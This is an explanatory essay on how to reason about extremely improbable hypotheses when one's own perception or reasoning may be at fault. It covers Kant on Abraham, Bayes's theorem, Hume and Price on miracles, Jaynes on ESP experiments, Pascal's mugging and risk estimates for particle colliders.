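# Acting on extremely improbable hypotheses when one's own reasoning may be at fault

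## What is the problem?

People sometimes encounter apparent evidence for something so improbable that a trick or a fault in their own mind would explain the evidence better. A man may hear what seems to be the voice of God, or a stranger may claim magical powers and offer to use them for a price. Philosophers ask what such a person should believe, and whether the stakes can ever be high enough to justify acting on the improbable hypothesis. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave one of the clearest early treatments when he asked what Abraham should have done on hearing a seemingly divine command to kill his son.

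### Kant on Abraham

In the Book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac as a burnt offering on a mountain. Abraham binds Isaac, lays him on the wood and picks up the knife before God intervenes. The scriptures of Judaism, Christianity and Islam all praise Abraham's obedience, though most Muslim interpreters think the son was Ishmael. Kant thought Abraham should have refused.

Kant's best-known statement of the point is a footnote in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct* (Palmquist and Rudisill, 2009) quotes the reply Kant thought Abraham should have given the voice: "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain." Abraham should then have added that he was not certain the apparition was God, and never could be, even if the voice came from the open sky. In the main text, Kant argues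 that human senses take in finite things and cannot distinguish an infinite being from a merely impressive one. So even if God spoke to someone, that person could not know who was speaking. But if the voice commands something contrary to the moral law, the hearer can know that it is not God's and must treat it as an illusion, however majestic it seems.

Palmquist and Rudisill illustrate the limit on the senses with two railway tracks, one a thousand miles long and the other endless. Both narrow to a vanishing point, and an observer standing between them, far from either end of the finite track, could not tell by looking which was which, even with a better view of the same kind.

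Kant had already used the story twice in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). *Kant's Critical Analysis of the Story of Abraham* (Mahboobi-Arani, 2025) traces all three discussions. In the first, a passage on miracles, Kant gives a test for ruling out God as the source of a command, which is whether the command flatly contradicts morality. His example is a father ordered to kill a son who is, as far as the father knows, innocent. Kant admits that no such test would reliably expose a devil, because an evil spirit could recommend good deeds to pass for an angel.

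In the second discussion, an inquisitor is about to condemn a heretic to death and believes that God wants it done. Kant grants an extremely remote possibility that God might have ordered such a thing. But the inquisitor knows of the order only through documents that other people wrote and interpreted, and any of them may have made a mistake. Kant adds that a mistake is possible even when the command seems to come directly from God, as it did to Abraham. He draws from this the strict rule that a person must be sure an act is not wrong before doing it. He contrasts this rule with "probabilism", the doctrine that a person may do something as long as they think it may well be right.

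Kant's argument does not make him an enemy of religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Religion* (2004), he limited what people can claim to know about God in order to leave room for faith. His argument would hold even if God sometimes spoke to people. As Bernard (2015) says in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, Kant's objection is more about what Abraham could know than about what a real divine command would permit.

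Abraham's defenders reply that he knew more than Kant allows. In Palmquist and Rudisill's version, God had earlier promised Abraham a great nation of descendants through Isaac, whom Sarah bore long after the usual age for having children. Isaac had no children yet, so if the promise was good, he could not die on the mountain, or at least could not stay dead. Palmquist and Rudisill compare Abraham to a magician's assistant who pushes a sword through a box with someone inside, trusting that the magician has made sure no one will be hurt. On this reading, it does not matter whose voice gave the order, because a demon could not defeat the promise either.

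This is a fair reply to the charge that Abraham *intended* murder, because a man who sincerely expects no lasting harm does not intend any. It is a much weaker reply to Kant's point about knowledge, because the promise, too, was something Abraham took God to have said. Isaac's birth is better evidence, since the whole household could see the baby, but a surprising birth falls far short of proving that a knife will do no lasting damage. Palmquist and Rudisill treat the real source of the promise as irrelevant to their defence. They also concede that in the Christian version, where Abraham expects God to raise Isaac from the dead, he would be a murderer if the voice were not God's. In *Fear and Trembling* (1843), the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard instead defended Abraham's faith as going beyond reason altogether, which does not answer Kant's point about knowledge.

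### Three explanations of one experience

Abraham's problem does not depend on theology. An agent has an experience that seems to support an extraordinary hypothesis, and there are three possible explanations. The hypothesis may be true. The agent may be malfunctioning, which here means any failure of perception, memory or reasoning that produces beliefs unconnected with the facts, including hallucination and delusion. Or someone may be deceiving the agent, such as a devil in Kant's discussion or a con artist with a hidden loudspeaker in a modern version.

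A genuine message, a hallucination and a con artist's trick can feel exactly the same, so the vividness of the experience does little to tell them apart. They differ in what else the agent should doubt. If Abraham is hallucinating, there is no voice, and the mind he would use to think the matter over may also be unreliable. If a con artist is at work, the voice is real and Abraham hears it correctly, but somebody has chosen the evidence to influence what he does next. A deceiver can also make the story as grand as the purpose requires with no extra effort. These possibilities can combine. A deluded person is easier to deceive, and a person who receives a genuine message can still misunderstand it.

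### Probabilities and stakes

Kant divides beliefs into certain and uncertain ones, but most later work on the problem uses degrees of probability. The example of a smoke alarm is enough to introduce the terms.

Suppose an alarm wakes someone at three in the morning. Before it sounded, the probability of a fire that night was, say, 1 in 10,000. This is the *prior probability* (often written *p*), the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence arrives. Suppose also that the alarm always sounds when there is a fire, and that it sounds on 1 in 100 nights without one, because of steam or a dying battery. The noise is then 100 times as probable if there is a fire as if there is not. This figure is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis.

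Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The prior odds of a fire are 1 to 9,999, so multiplying by 100 gives odds of about 1 to 100. The *posterior probability*, meaning the probability of a fire given the noise, is therefore about 1 in 101, or 1 per cent. Counting nights gives the same answer. In 10,000 nights there will be about one real fire and about a hundred false alarms, and the sleeper cannot tell them apart by the noise. A fire is still improbable despite the strong evidence, because false alarms far outnumber real fires. The possibility of hallucination or deceit similarly limits what a voice from heaven can show.

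The sleeper should still get up. The standard explanation uses *expected utility*, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that getting up to check has a value of −1, for the lost sleep, and always prevents the worst, and that sleeping through a fire has a value of −10,000. Staying in bed then has an expected utility of −10,000 × 1/101, or about −99, while getting up has an expected utility of −1.

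The same arithmetic gives a much stranger result in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises so vast a finite benefit that even a tiny chance of honesty seems to justify paying. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it after Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the original version, in which the stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3^^^^3 simulated people if refused. (The much smaller number 3^^^3 is already a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion threes high.) *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, turns the idea into a dialogue with more manageable figures. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet,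 which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so he calculates an expected return of 100 happy days for giving up one, and hands over the wallet.

The case arises because the amount promised can grow without limit while the promise takes hardly any longer to state. Yudkowsky posed it as a difficulty for formal versions of Occam's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3 people, so the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks. A person would probably laugh and walk on, but Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence might multiply the stakes by the probability and act on the result. His post ends without a satisfactory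 solution.

When Pascal calls the story very improbable, Bostrom's mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible", and later teases him for being so confident that he can tell a liar from an honest man. Kant used human fallibility as a reason to distrust the voice, whereas the mugger uses it as a reason to distrust Pascal's dismissal of the story. Both uses are legitimate up to a point, and much of the difficulty comes from having to apply them to the same person at the same time.

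### Belief and action

The problem involves two separate questions. The first is how probable the hypothesis is, given the evidence and given how often minds go wrong and people lie. The second is what the agent should do, given that probability.

Bostrom's Pascal is almost certain that the mugger is lying, but he pays anyway. Someone else could accept the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth and refuse to pay. They would disagree only about how to act on very small probabilities, so more evidence about the Seventh Dimension, where the mugger claims to come from, would not settle the disagreement.

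Kant holds that the father must not kill his son while there is any doubt, however small, that the voice is God's, so Kant does not need to estimate a probability. Mahboobi-Arani stresses that Kant also feared the social consequences of letting anyone, even a prophet, claim an exception to the moral law because of a private command. Someone who maximises expected utility, however, has to ask how large the doubt is and what God has promised in return, and a large enough promise could make the calculation favour killing the son.

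People often take precautions against unlikely events, and they are right to. If the chance of a serious crash on a short trip is one in a million, a driver is almost certain to arrive safely, but fastening a seat belt is still worthwhile because it takes two seconds and might save a life. So anyone who wants to refuse to pay the mugger needs a reason beyond the fact that the hypothesis is very unlikely.

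Some possible differences between these cases and wearing a seat belt are obvious. A seat belt is a minor inconvenience on trips without a crash, whereas Abraham's obedience, if the voice is not God's, kills a child for no reason. Statistics also support wearing a seat belt. Investigators have counted a great many crashes, and the driver's own state of mind hardly affects the totals. No comparable data exist on how often people who claim to be wizards are telling the truth. Pascal has to estimate his 1 in 10 quadrillion using only his own judgment, in a dark alley, while a man who wants his wallet tries to influence the estimate.

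## How does the possibility of error limit what evidence can show?

In the smoke-alarm example, false alarms kept the probability of a fire down to about 1 per cent, even though the alarm never missed a real fire. A similar limit applies to any evidence that an error could also produce. Bayes's theorem, the rule behind that calculation, gives the size of the limit.

### The ceiling

Call the hypothesis H and the evidence E. Here E means the whole experience as it seems to the person having it, such as seeming to see an angel at the foot of the bed. H may be true and lead to E. The probability of this is p, the prior probability of H, multiplied by the probability of E if H is true. Alternatively, H may be false and some error or deception may produce E anyway. The probability of that whole combination is the *false-report probability*, e. The posterior probability of H is the share of the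 total that comes from H being true:

posterior = p × P(E if H is true) / [p × P(E if H is true) + e]

No probability is greater than 1, so the term p × P(E if H is true) can never be more than p. Putting p in its place gives the highest value the posterior can reach:

posterior ≤ p / (p + e)

Suppose p is 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, and e is 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Imagine a trillion people in this position. On average, one of them sees a real angel, and a million see something exactly like it because of a fever, a drug or a prankster. So if someone sees an angel, the chance that it is real is about one in a million. The experience has made the hypothesis a million times more probable, but the hypothesis is still almost certainly false.

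The likelihood ratio shows the same limit. It is at most about 1/e, which here is a million, because the experience has a probability of about e without a real angel and at most 1 with one. Reaching even odds from a prior of one in a trillion would take a ratio of about a trillion. In general, the person can reach even odds only if e is no larger than the prior, p.

A brighter angel does not by itself raise the ceiling on how strongly the evidence can favor a real angel, because the formula already sets the probability that a real angel would produce exactly this experience at 1. Brightness helps only if errors and tricks produce bright angels less often than dim ones, which would make e smaller. That may well be true of pranks, since a bright angel is harder to stage. It is less clear for hallucinations, since a brain that can produce a dim angel can perhaps produce a bright one too.

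### Errors that produce this very evidence

Using the general rate of malfunction as e leads to absurd results. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and one winner, and a newspaper misprints the winning number once in a thousand draws. It reports that ticket 4,182,603 won. The prior probability that this ticket would win was 10⁻⁷, which is 10,000 times smaller than the misprint rate of 10⁻³. If e were 10⁻³, the ceiling would be about 1 in 10,000, and nobody could learn from a newspaper which ticket had won.

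But most misprints would show some other number. If a misprint is equally likely to show any number, only one in ten million shows 4,182,603, so e is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that this ticket wins and the paper prints it correctly is almost 10⁻⁷. So the report is about 1,000 times more likely to be right than to be a misprint, and the reader can be about 99.9 per cent sure of it. The size of the lottery makes no difference, because ten times as many tickets would make both this win and this particular misprint ten times less probable.

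In *Pascal's Muggle*, a later essay on the mugging, Yudkowsky points out that a person who tosses a coin twenty times and writes down the results comes to believe in a sequence whose prior probability was about one in a million. People make recording errors far more often than that, but an error has no particular tendency to produce the sequence on the page rather than one of the million others.

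Suppose someone guesses a 30-digit number, watches a machine draw 30 random digits, and seems to see exactly the number they guessed. The prior probability of a correct guess is 10⁻³⁰. Without the guess, they could trust their eyes, as with the lottery. If they hallucinated a number once in ten million draws, and a hallucination was equally likely to show any number, the chance of hallucinating this one would be 10⁻³⁷, far less than the 10⁻³⁰ chance that the machine drew it.

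The guess changes this because the person has the number in mind before the draw, so an error no longer has to produce it by chance. The person may be so eager to win that they see the number they hoped for. They may read an ordinary number correctly and then wrongly remember it as their guess. Or a prankster may have overheard the guess and be controlling the machine. If the chance of all such errors and tricks together is one in a billion, the ceiling is 10⁻³⁰ divided by about 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻²¹. A longer number would lower the ceiling further, since each extra digit makes p ten times smaller and hardly changes e.

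A very low prior probability makes evidence suspicious only if errors would tend to produce that evidence in particular.

### Hume and Price on miracles

People were already arguing about this question in the eighteenth century, using miracles as their examples. The Scottish philosopher David Hume published his essay "Of Miracles" in 1748 as part of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. The essay is about testimony, not what people see for themselves. Hume argues that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. When someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened.

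Hume argued that everyone's experience is that the dead stay dead, whereas people often lie and make mistakes. He thought they do so even more when religion is involved, because audiences enjoy wonders and a believer may think a lie worthwhile in a holy cause. He concluded that no human testimony could prove a miracle well enough to found a religion on it. He imagined reports that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and then come back to rule England for three more years. Even if her doctors, the whole court and Parliament swore to it, Hume said, he would not be in the least inclined to believe them.

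One of the best replies to Hume came from Richard Price, a minister and mathematician who had arranged the posthumous publication of Bayes's work on probability. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) reports that Price finally used this mathematics against Hume in a 1767 book. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, the philosopher of science John Earman reprints Price's argument alongside Hume's essay, tests both with modern probability theory, and is much harder on Hume.

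Price pointed out that people constantly, and rightly, believe very improbable things on the word of one ordinary witness. Any particular lottery result is extremely improbable, but an ordinary report is enough to establish it. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than a mistake in the newspaper, so under Hume's rule, as Price understood it, readers should reject all nine stories, although six are true. Price concluded that only dishonesty and honest mistakes make testimony less reliable, not improbability in itself.

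The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later worked out when Price's conclusion holds. Suppose someone draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and a witness who gives false reports one time in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10, as Price would have said. Laplace then considered an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, where the same witness announces that a white ball was drawn. The prior probability is again 1 in 1,000, but the probability that the report is true is only 9/1008, less than 1 per cent. The results differ because a false report in the first case could name any of 999 numbers and would rarely name 79, whereas every false report of a black ball must be "white".

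Price missed this difference, and one of his examples is wrong as a result. He imagined someone drawing a ball in the dark from 99 white balls and one black one, with an honest witness who is mistaken one time in ten. Price says that if the witness reports a black ball, the odds are still nine to one that the report is true. But suppose the witness misjudges either colour equally often, and consider a thousand draws. About ten of the balls are black, and the witness reports nine of them correctly. The other 990 are white, and the witness mistakes 99 of them for black. So only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball are true, or one in twelve.

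Price would be right if "mistaken one time in ten" meant that one in ten of the witness's reports of a black ball from such a heap was false. His newspaper example does work this way, because he stipulates that two-thirds of the paper's reports are true even when the events are unusual, so about six of the nine stories are true. But how often a particular kind of report is false is a different quantity from how often the witness makes mistakes, because the first depends on how rare the event is.

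Price did see that some improbable events are more likely than others to attract false reports. He observed that people hesitate more to believe that ticket number 1 came out first in a lottery than that number 1,500 did, though both were equally likely. Number 1 makes a better story, so there is more reason to invent it. He also imagined a group who bet that a certain number will come out first. If a man who knows about the bet reports that number, they should be suspicious, even if he has no money on it. They should believe a stranger who gives the same report without having heard of the bet. Laplace calculated the effect in a similar case. If his witness has a stake on number 79 and chooses it for one in nine of his false reports, the probability that a report of 79 is true falls from 90 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Someone who seems to see their own guess come up is in the same position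 as the man who knows about the bet, and can get a stranger's report only by asking someone who doesn't know the guess.

Hume was therefore right to compare the prior probability of the miracle with the probability that someone is deceiving or deceived. One modern translation of his rule into probabilities, which Earman credits to Gillies and Sobel, is that p must be greater than e. Earman agrees that this is necessary for a miracle to be more probable than not, but notes that it is not sufficient, because a witness might not have reported a real miracle, which makes the report weaker evidence. Hume also had good reason to think e is unusually high for miracles, since people invent resurrections and miraculous cures because they are wonderful, a motive they don't have for inventing a particular ticket number.

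Earman says that how closely miracles resemble the case of the white ball depends on the details. A witness who reports a man walking on a lake may have been looking at empty water, or at a man hanging from wires too thin to see. Finding out how often each situation leads to such a report takes investigation, and Earman complains that Hume did very little.

Hume was wrong to conclude from his rule that testimony could never be good enough, because if p is above zero, a small enough e will always overcome it. In the early editions of the essay, Hume wrote that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability. In 1768, the year after Price's book came out, he changed this to "has ever amounted to". He had told Price in a letter that Price's way of putting the controversy was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". Earman is not sure that Price caused the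 change, because Hume had already qualified the claim in a footnote twenty years earlier.

Hume's deeper mistake was to treat uniform experience as a "proof" against any exception. Earman takes this to mean a prior probability of zero, which no evidence could raise. He points out that physicists still spend money looking for proton decay, though they have never seen it. Hume's own example shows the danger. An Indian prince who has never been anywhere cold refuses to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", and perhaps he did, given what he knew. But frost exists, and the prince must be able to learn about it from people who have seen it.

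### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes applied a modern version of Hume's argument to real data in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory*. He says that giving extrasensory perception (ESP), such as telepathy, a prior probability of zero would be too dogmatic, because then no amount of evidence could change one's mind. His own prior is about one in ten billion.

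In the section *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, Jaynes discusses card-guessing experiments that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart had a 1 in 5 chance of guessing each card correctly by luck. In 37,100 trials she was right 9,410 times, or 25.4 per cent of the time. Chance would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above what chance predicts. If the only possibilities were luck and a telepathic gift that gave her a 25.4 per cent success rate, the results would favour telepathy by a factor of about 10¹³⁶, and even a prior probability of one in ten billion for telepathy would hardly matter.

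Jaynes still did not believe it, because there were other possible explanations. The records may have contained mistakes, Mrs Stewart may have tricked the researchers with a little mirror, or the researchers may have left out her bad days or made up the whole experiment. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", even the honest mistakes, and assumes for the sake of argument that they could produce 9,410 correct guesses about as easily as telepathy could. The factor of 10¹³⁶ then rules out luck but does not favour telepathy over deception. Their relative probability still depends on the ratio of their priors, so the ceiling on the probability of telepathy is again p/(p + e).

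Suppose the prior probability of some such deception was 1 in 1,000. (Jaynes gives no figure, but he thinks each kind of deception more probable than telepathy.) Before seeing the results, a reader would have been about 99.9 per cent sure that the experiment was sound and that Mrs Stewart had no special powers. The results rule out luck and make deception almost certain. They also make telepathy a thousand times more probable, but only raise it from one in ten billion to one in ten million. Stronger evidence against luck should therefore make the reader more confident that there was error or fraud, even though this first seemed very unlikely.

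More correct guesses under the same conditions would not help the case for ESP, because a mirror or a dishonest record-keeper could produce them too. As Jaynes says, supporters of ESP first have to make deception less probable in the reader's mind than ESP itself. He adds that later work on Soal's experiments supported the deception hypothesis.

In *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, Meehl and Scriven object to a critic who used Hume's reasoning to accuse ESP researchers of fraud. They argue that if modern science does not rule out ESP, a sceptic has no right to make such accusations in advance. They compare the critic to someone who might have called Michelson and Morley liars because their experiment on the speed of light did not fit the physics of the time.

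This is a disagreement about p. If telepathy had a prior probability of 1 in 100 and deception 1 in 1,000, the ceiling would be about 91 per cent, and Mrs Stewart's results would be very persuasive. Meehl and Scriven are right that calling something impossible does not justify a tiny p. But a reader can assign a low p without proof that ESP contradicts physics, and can think fraud more probable than telepathy without evidence against any particular researcher.

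Jaynes admits that honest people will sometimes be disbelieved because of this. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after meteorites fell at L'Aigle in 1803 and left fragments for French scientists to study. Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst met similar disbelief when they found a way of analysing signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thinks people would have believed a claim of a 50 per cent improvement at once. Instead, other researchers thought it more probable that the two were charlatans. They won people over by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data. This made deception a much less plausible explanation, which an even more impressive claim could not have done.

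There may be a limit to how far anyone can reduce e. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) His intended victim assigns the offer a prior probability of one in a googolplex, and refuses to pay even after the mugger opens a fiery hole in the sky. He says that all his neurons might rearrange themselves by chance in a way that faked the same evidence, and that the probability of this, though tiny, is still greater than one in a googolplex. He is right according to the formula, and nothing he could see would make the offer probable. Yudkowsky presents this as a problem, because a prior that low is in practice no different from the zero that Jaynes called too dogmatic.

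## Can a fallible reasoner assign a probability that low?

A natural objection is that nobody is entitled to a prior as low as one in a googolplex. People make mistakes in long division, so it seems absurd for anyone to be that sure about what a stranger can do. Bostrom's mugger saw that this objection helps him, because a higher probability strengthens the case for handing over the money.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

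Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made the objection precise. Their subject is disasters that could kill billions of people, for which scientists often calculate very low probabilities. Suppose some scientists calculate that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, let A mean that the argument is sound, and read the upright bar as "given". Then:

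P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The scientists have estimated only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, which makes the total about a thousand times the scientists' figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the scientists had made a mistake, not that they had been right and very unlucky.

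The estimate of one in a billion could be too high or too low, but these possibilities do not cancel out, because the true probability can be lower by at most one in a billion and could be higher by far more.

To judge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database had been retracted. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the most prestigious ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum because many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted, though they admit that physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers. They also look at hospital drug charts, where about 1 or 2 per cent of entries give the wrong dose even though a patient's life may depend on the right one. They conclude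 that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip in each simple calculation is not unreasonable.

A real example comes from physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. But everyone who considers the question will find that their planet has survived, however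 dangerous such collisions are, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction.

When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The physicists' argument was flawed, but the danger was no greater than they had thought. A flaw in a safety argument need not make disaster likely, because the formula depends as much on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails, as on the chance of a flaw.

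The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano concluded in a safety analysis that there was no significant risk, but they didn't give a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. By the formula, a number that small adds practically nothing to P(X), and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

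Ord and colleagues therefore work backwards from the risk that society might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million, because destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. It may well be that low, but they say that nobody had argued for such a figure, and that the safety analysis should not settle the question until someone does.

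Extra arguments can reduce the doubt. Giddings and Mangano gave three that the collider's black holes would not endanger the Earth. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes decay at once. Second, any stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and the collider's could be dangerous when those from cosmic rays are not only if they lost it. Third, stable, neutral black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. However, a single mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

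Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept the scientists' figure of one in a billion. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million still brings the average to about one in ten million, a hundred times the scientists' figure.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

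The blogger Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, applies the idea to a hypothetical election in which a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning and there is no other information. Alexander would still be much less confident, because programmers write bugs and website staff sometimes attach the numbers to the wrong candidates. He calls the model's figure the internal level of confidence. His external level is the figure a person should accept after allowing for such mistakes.

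Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is worthless, and that without it the incumbent would have an even chance of winning. The probability that the incumbent loses is then about 0.5 per cent, five million times higher than the model's one in a billion. Alexander explains that any reason to distrust the model should move the estimate part of the way back to 50 per cent, because the model was the reason for moving away from it. Nobody would accept the same odds from an angel hallucinated by a madman just because the angel was as likely to have guessed too low as too high.

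A single argument can lower the probability of a hypothesis only so far. If someone is 99 per cent sure that an argument is sound, there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't and their original estimate stands, so the argument can make the hypothesis at most about a hundred times less probable. Alexander had seen people online use the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance of an LHC disaster at 1 in 10²⁵. That argument had a gap, because black holes made by cosmic rays might pass through the Earth while slower ones from the collider stayed. Giddings and Mangano turned to the dense stars to close it. Alexander's worst example is a creationist who put the odds that God created the living cell at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic was probably right, but it was for the chance that a cell's proteins would fall together at random, which is not how biologists think cells arose.

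The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) on how often people are wrong when they feel almost certain. In the first, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a drink or a gemstone, and gave the probability that they were right. When they were 100 per cent sure, they were right only 70 to 85 per cent of the time. In the second, volunteers decided which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, rather than the 99 per cent those odds imply. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

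Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein checked whether the volunteers had misunderstood odds. After a twenty-minute lecture on odds, people still gave 1,000 to 1 when about 5 to 1 would have matched how often they were right. In another version, 39 out of 42 people said they would bet money on their most confident answers.

These people felt sure and chose a large number to express the feeling, without calculating that they would be wrong one time in a million. The experiments are therefore a good reason to distrust that feeling, but a weaker reason to distrust a calculation. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. But nobody could get that kind of practice with one-in-a-trillion events, because they would hardly ever see one.

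### How to share out the doubt

Yudkowsky proposed a test for extreme confidence. Anyone who is 99.99 per cent sure of something should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and make about one mistake. He doubted that people could pass it even for statements such as "53 is a prime number".

Hallquist (2013), in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain*, replies that the test measures how long a person can stay careful. In a story Yudkowsky had mentioned, a man agrees to pay 100 dollars if 7 turns out not to be prime, then makes the same bet on 11, 13 and so on. He correctly refuses to bet on 27, 33, 39 and 49, but accepts 51, which is 3 × 17. He had become careless by then, which is no reason for him to have doubted 7. Hallquist checks 53 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the only primes that need testing, and can be very sure of the result. A person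 can have excellent grounds for one statement without being able to make thousands of others on equally good grounds.

Yudkowsky himself saw that the test gave strange results. In a passage Hallquist quotes, he says he could not make a million statements as safe as "the LHC will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. Yet he would worry much more about a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He admitted the inconsistency and left it unresolved.

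Fallibility cannot justify a minimum probability for every hypothesis, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose a stranger may be a wizard whose spell works only if the victim pays one exact sum between 1 cent and 10,000 dollars. This gives a million hypotheses, one for each possible sum, and at most one is true. Someone who feels too fallible to give any of them a probability below 1 in 1,000 ends up with probabilities that add up to at least 1,000, which amounts to expecting at least 1,000 of the hypotheses to be true.

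A fallible person can instead use the formula with A meaning that their reasons for rejecting all such spells are sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that those reasons are unsound. If they are, the million hypotheses still share a total probability of at most 1, which is at most one in a million each on average. The person's doubt therefore adds an average of no more than 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion, to each hypothesis. So a person who admits being fallible can assign probabilities this low, and here must do so for most of the hypotheses.

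In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger asks how anyone with an "error-prone neural brain" could be so sure. Yudkowsky replies that he will be wrong about many things, but that this cannot raise the probability of arbitrary statements, because his probabilities would then add up to more than 1. He concludes that a hypothesis must meet some condition, which he does not specify, before one worries about being overconfident in rejecting it.

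The sum limits only the average, so one hypothesis may deserve far more of the doubt than another. A hypothesis should get a larger share if there is some reason to think that it in particular would be true if the argument against it failed. If Alexander's election model is worthless, the challenger gets half the doubt because there are only two candidates. In a lottery with a billion players, a mistake about how the lottery works gives no reason to favour Bob, so his chance stays at one in a billion. A black hole at the LHC deserved some share because physicists had suggested that the collider might make one, and the usual assurance that it would evaporate depended on a process that some of them hoped the collider would test. Ord and colleagues contrast this with dropping a pencil. No known mechanism connects the pencil with the end of the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely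 to cause disaster.

Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2008), worried that the set of barely possible catastrophes is so large and vague that people have no rational way to tell which ones they can safely ignore.

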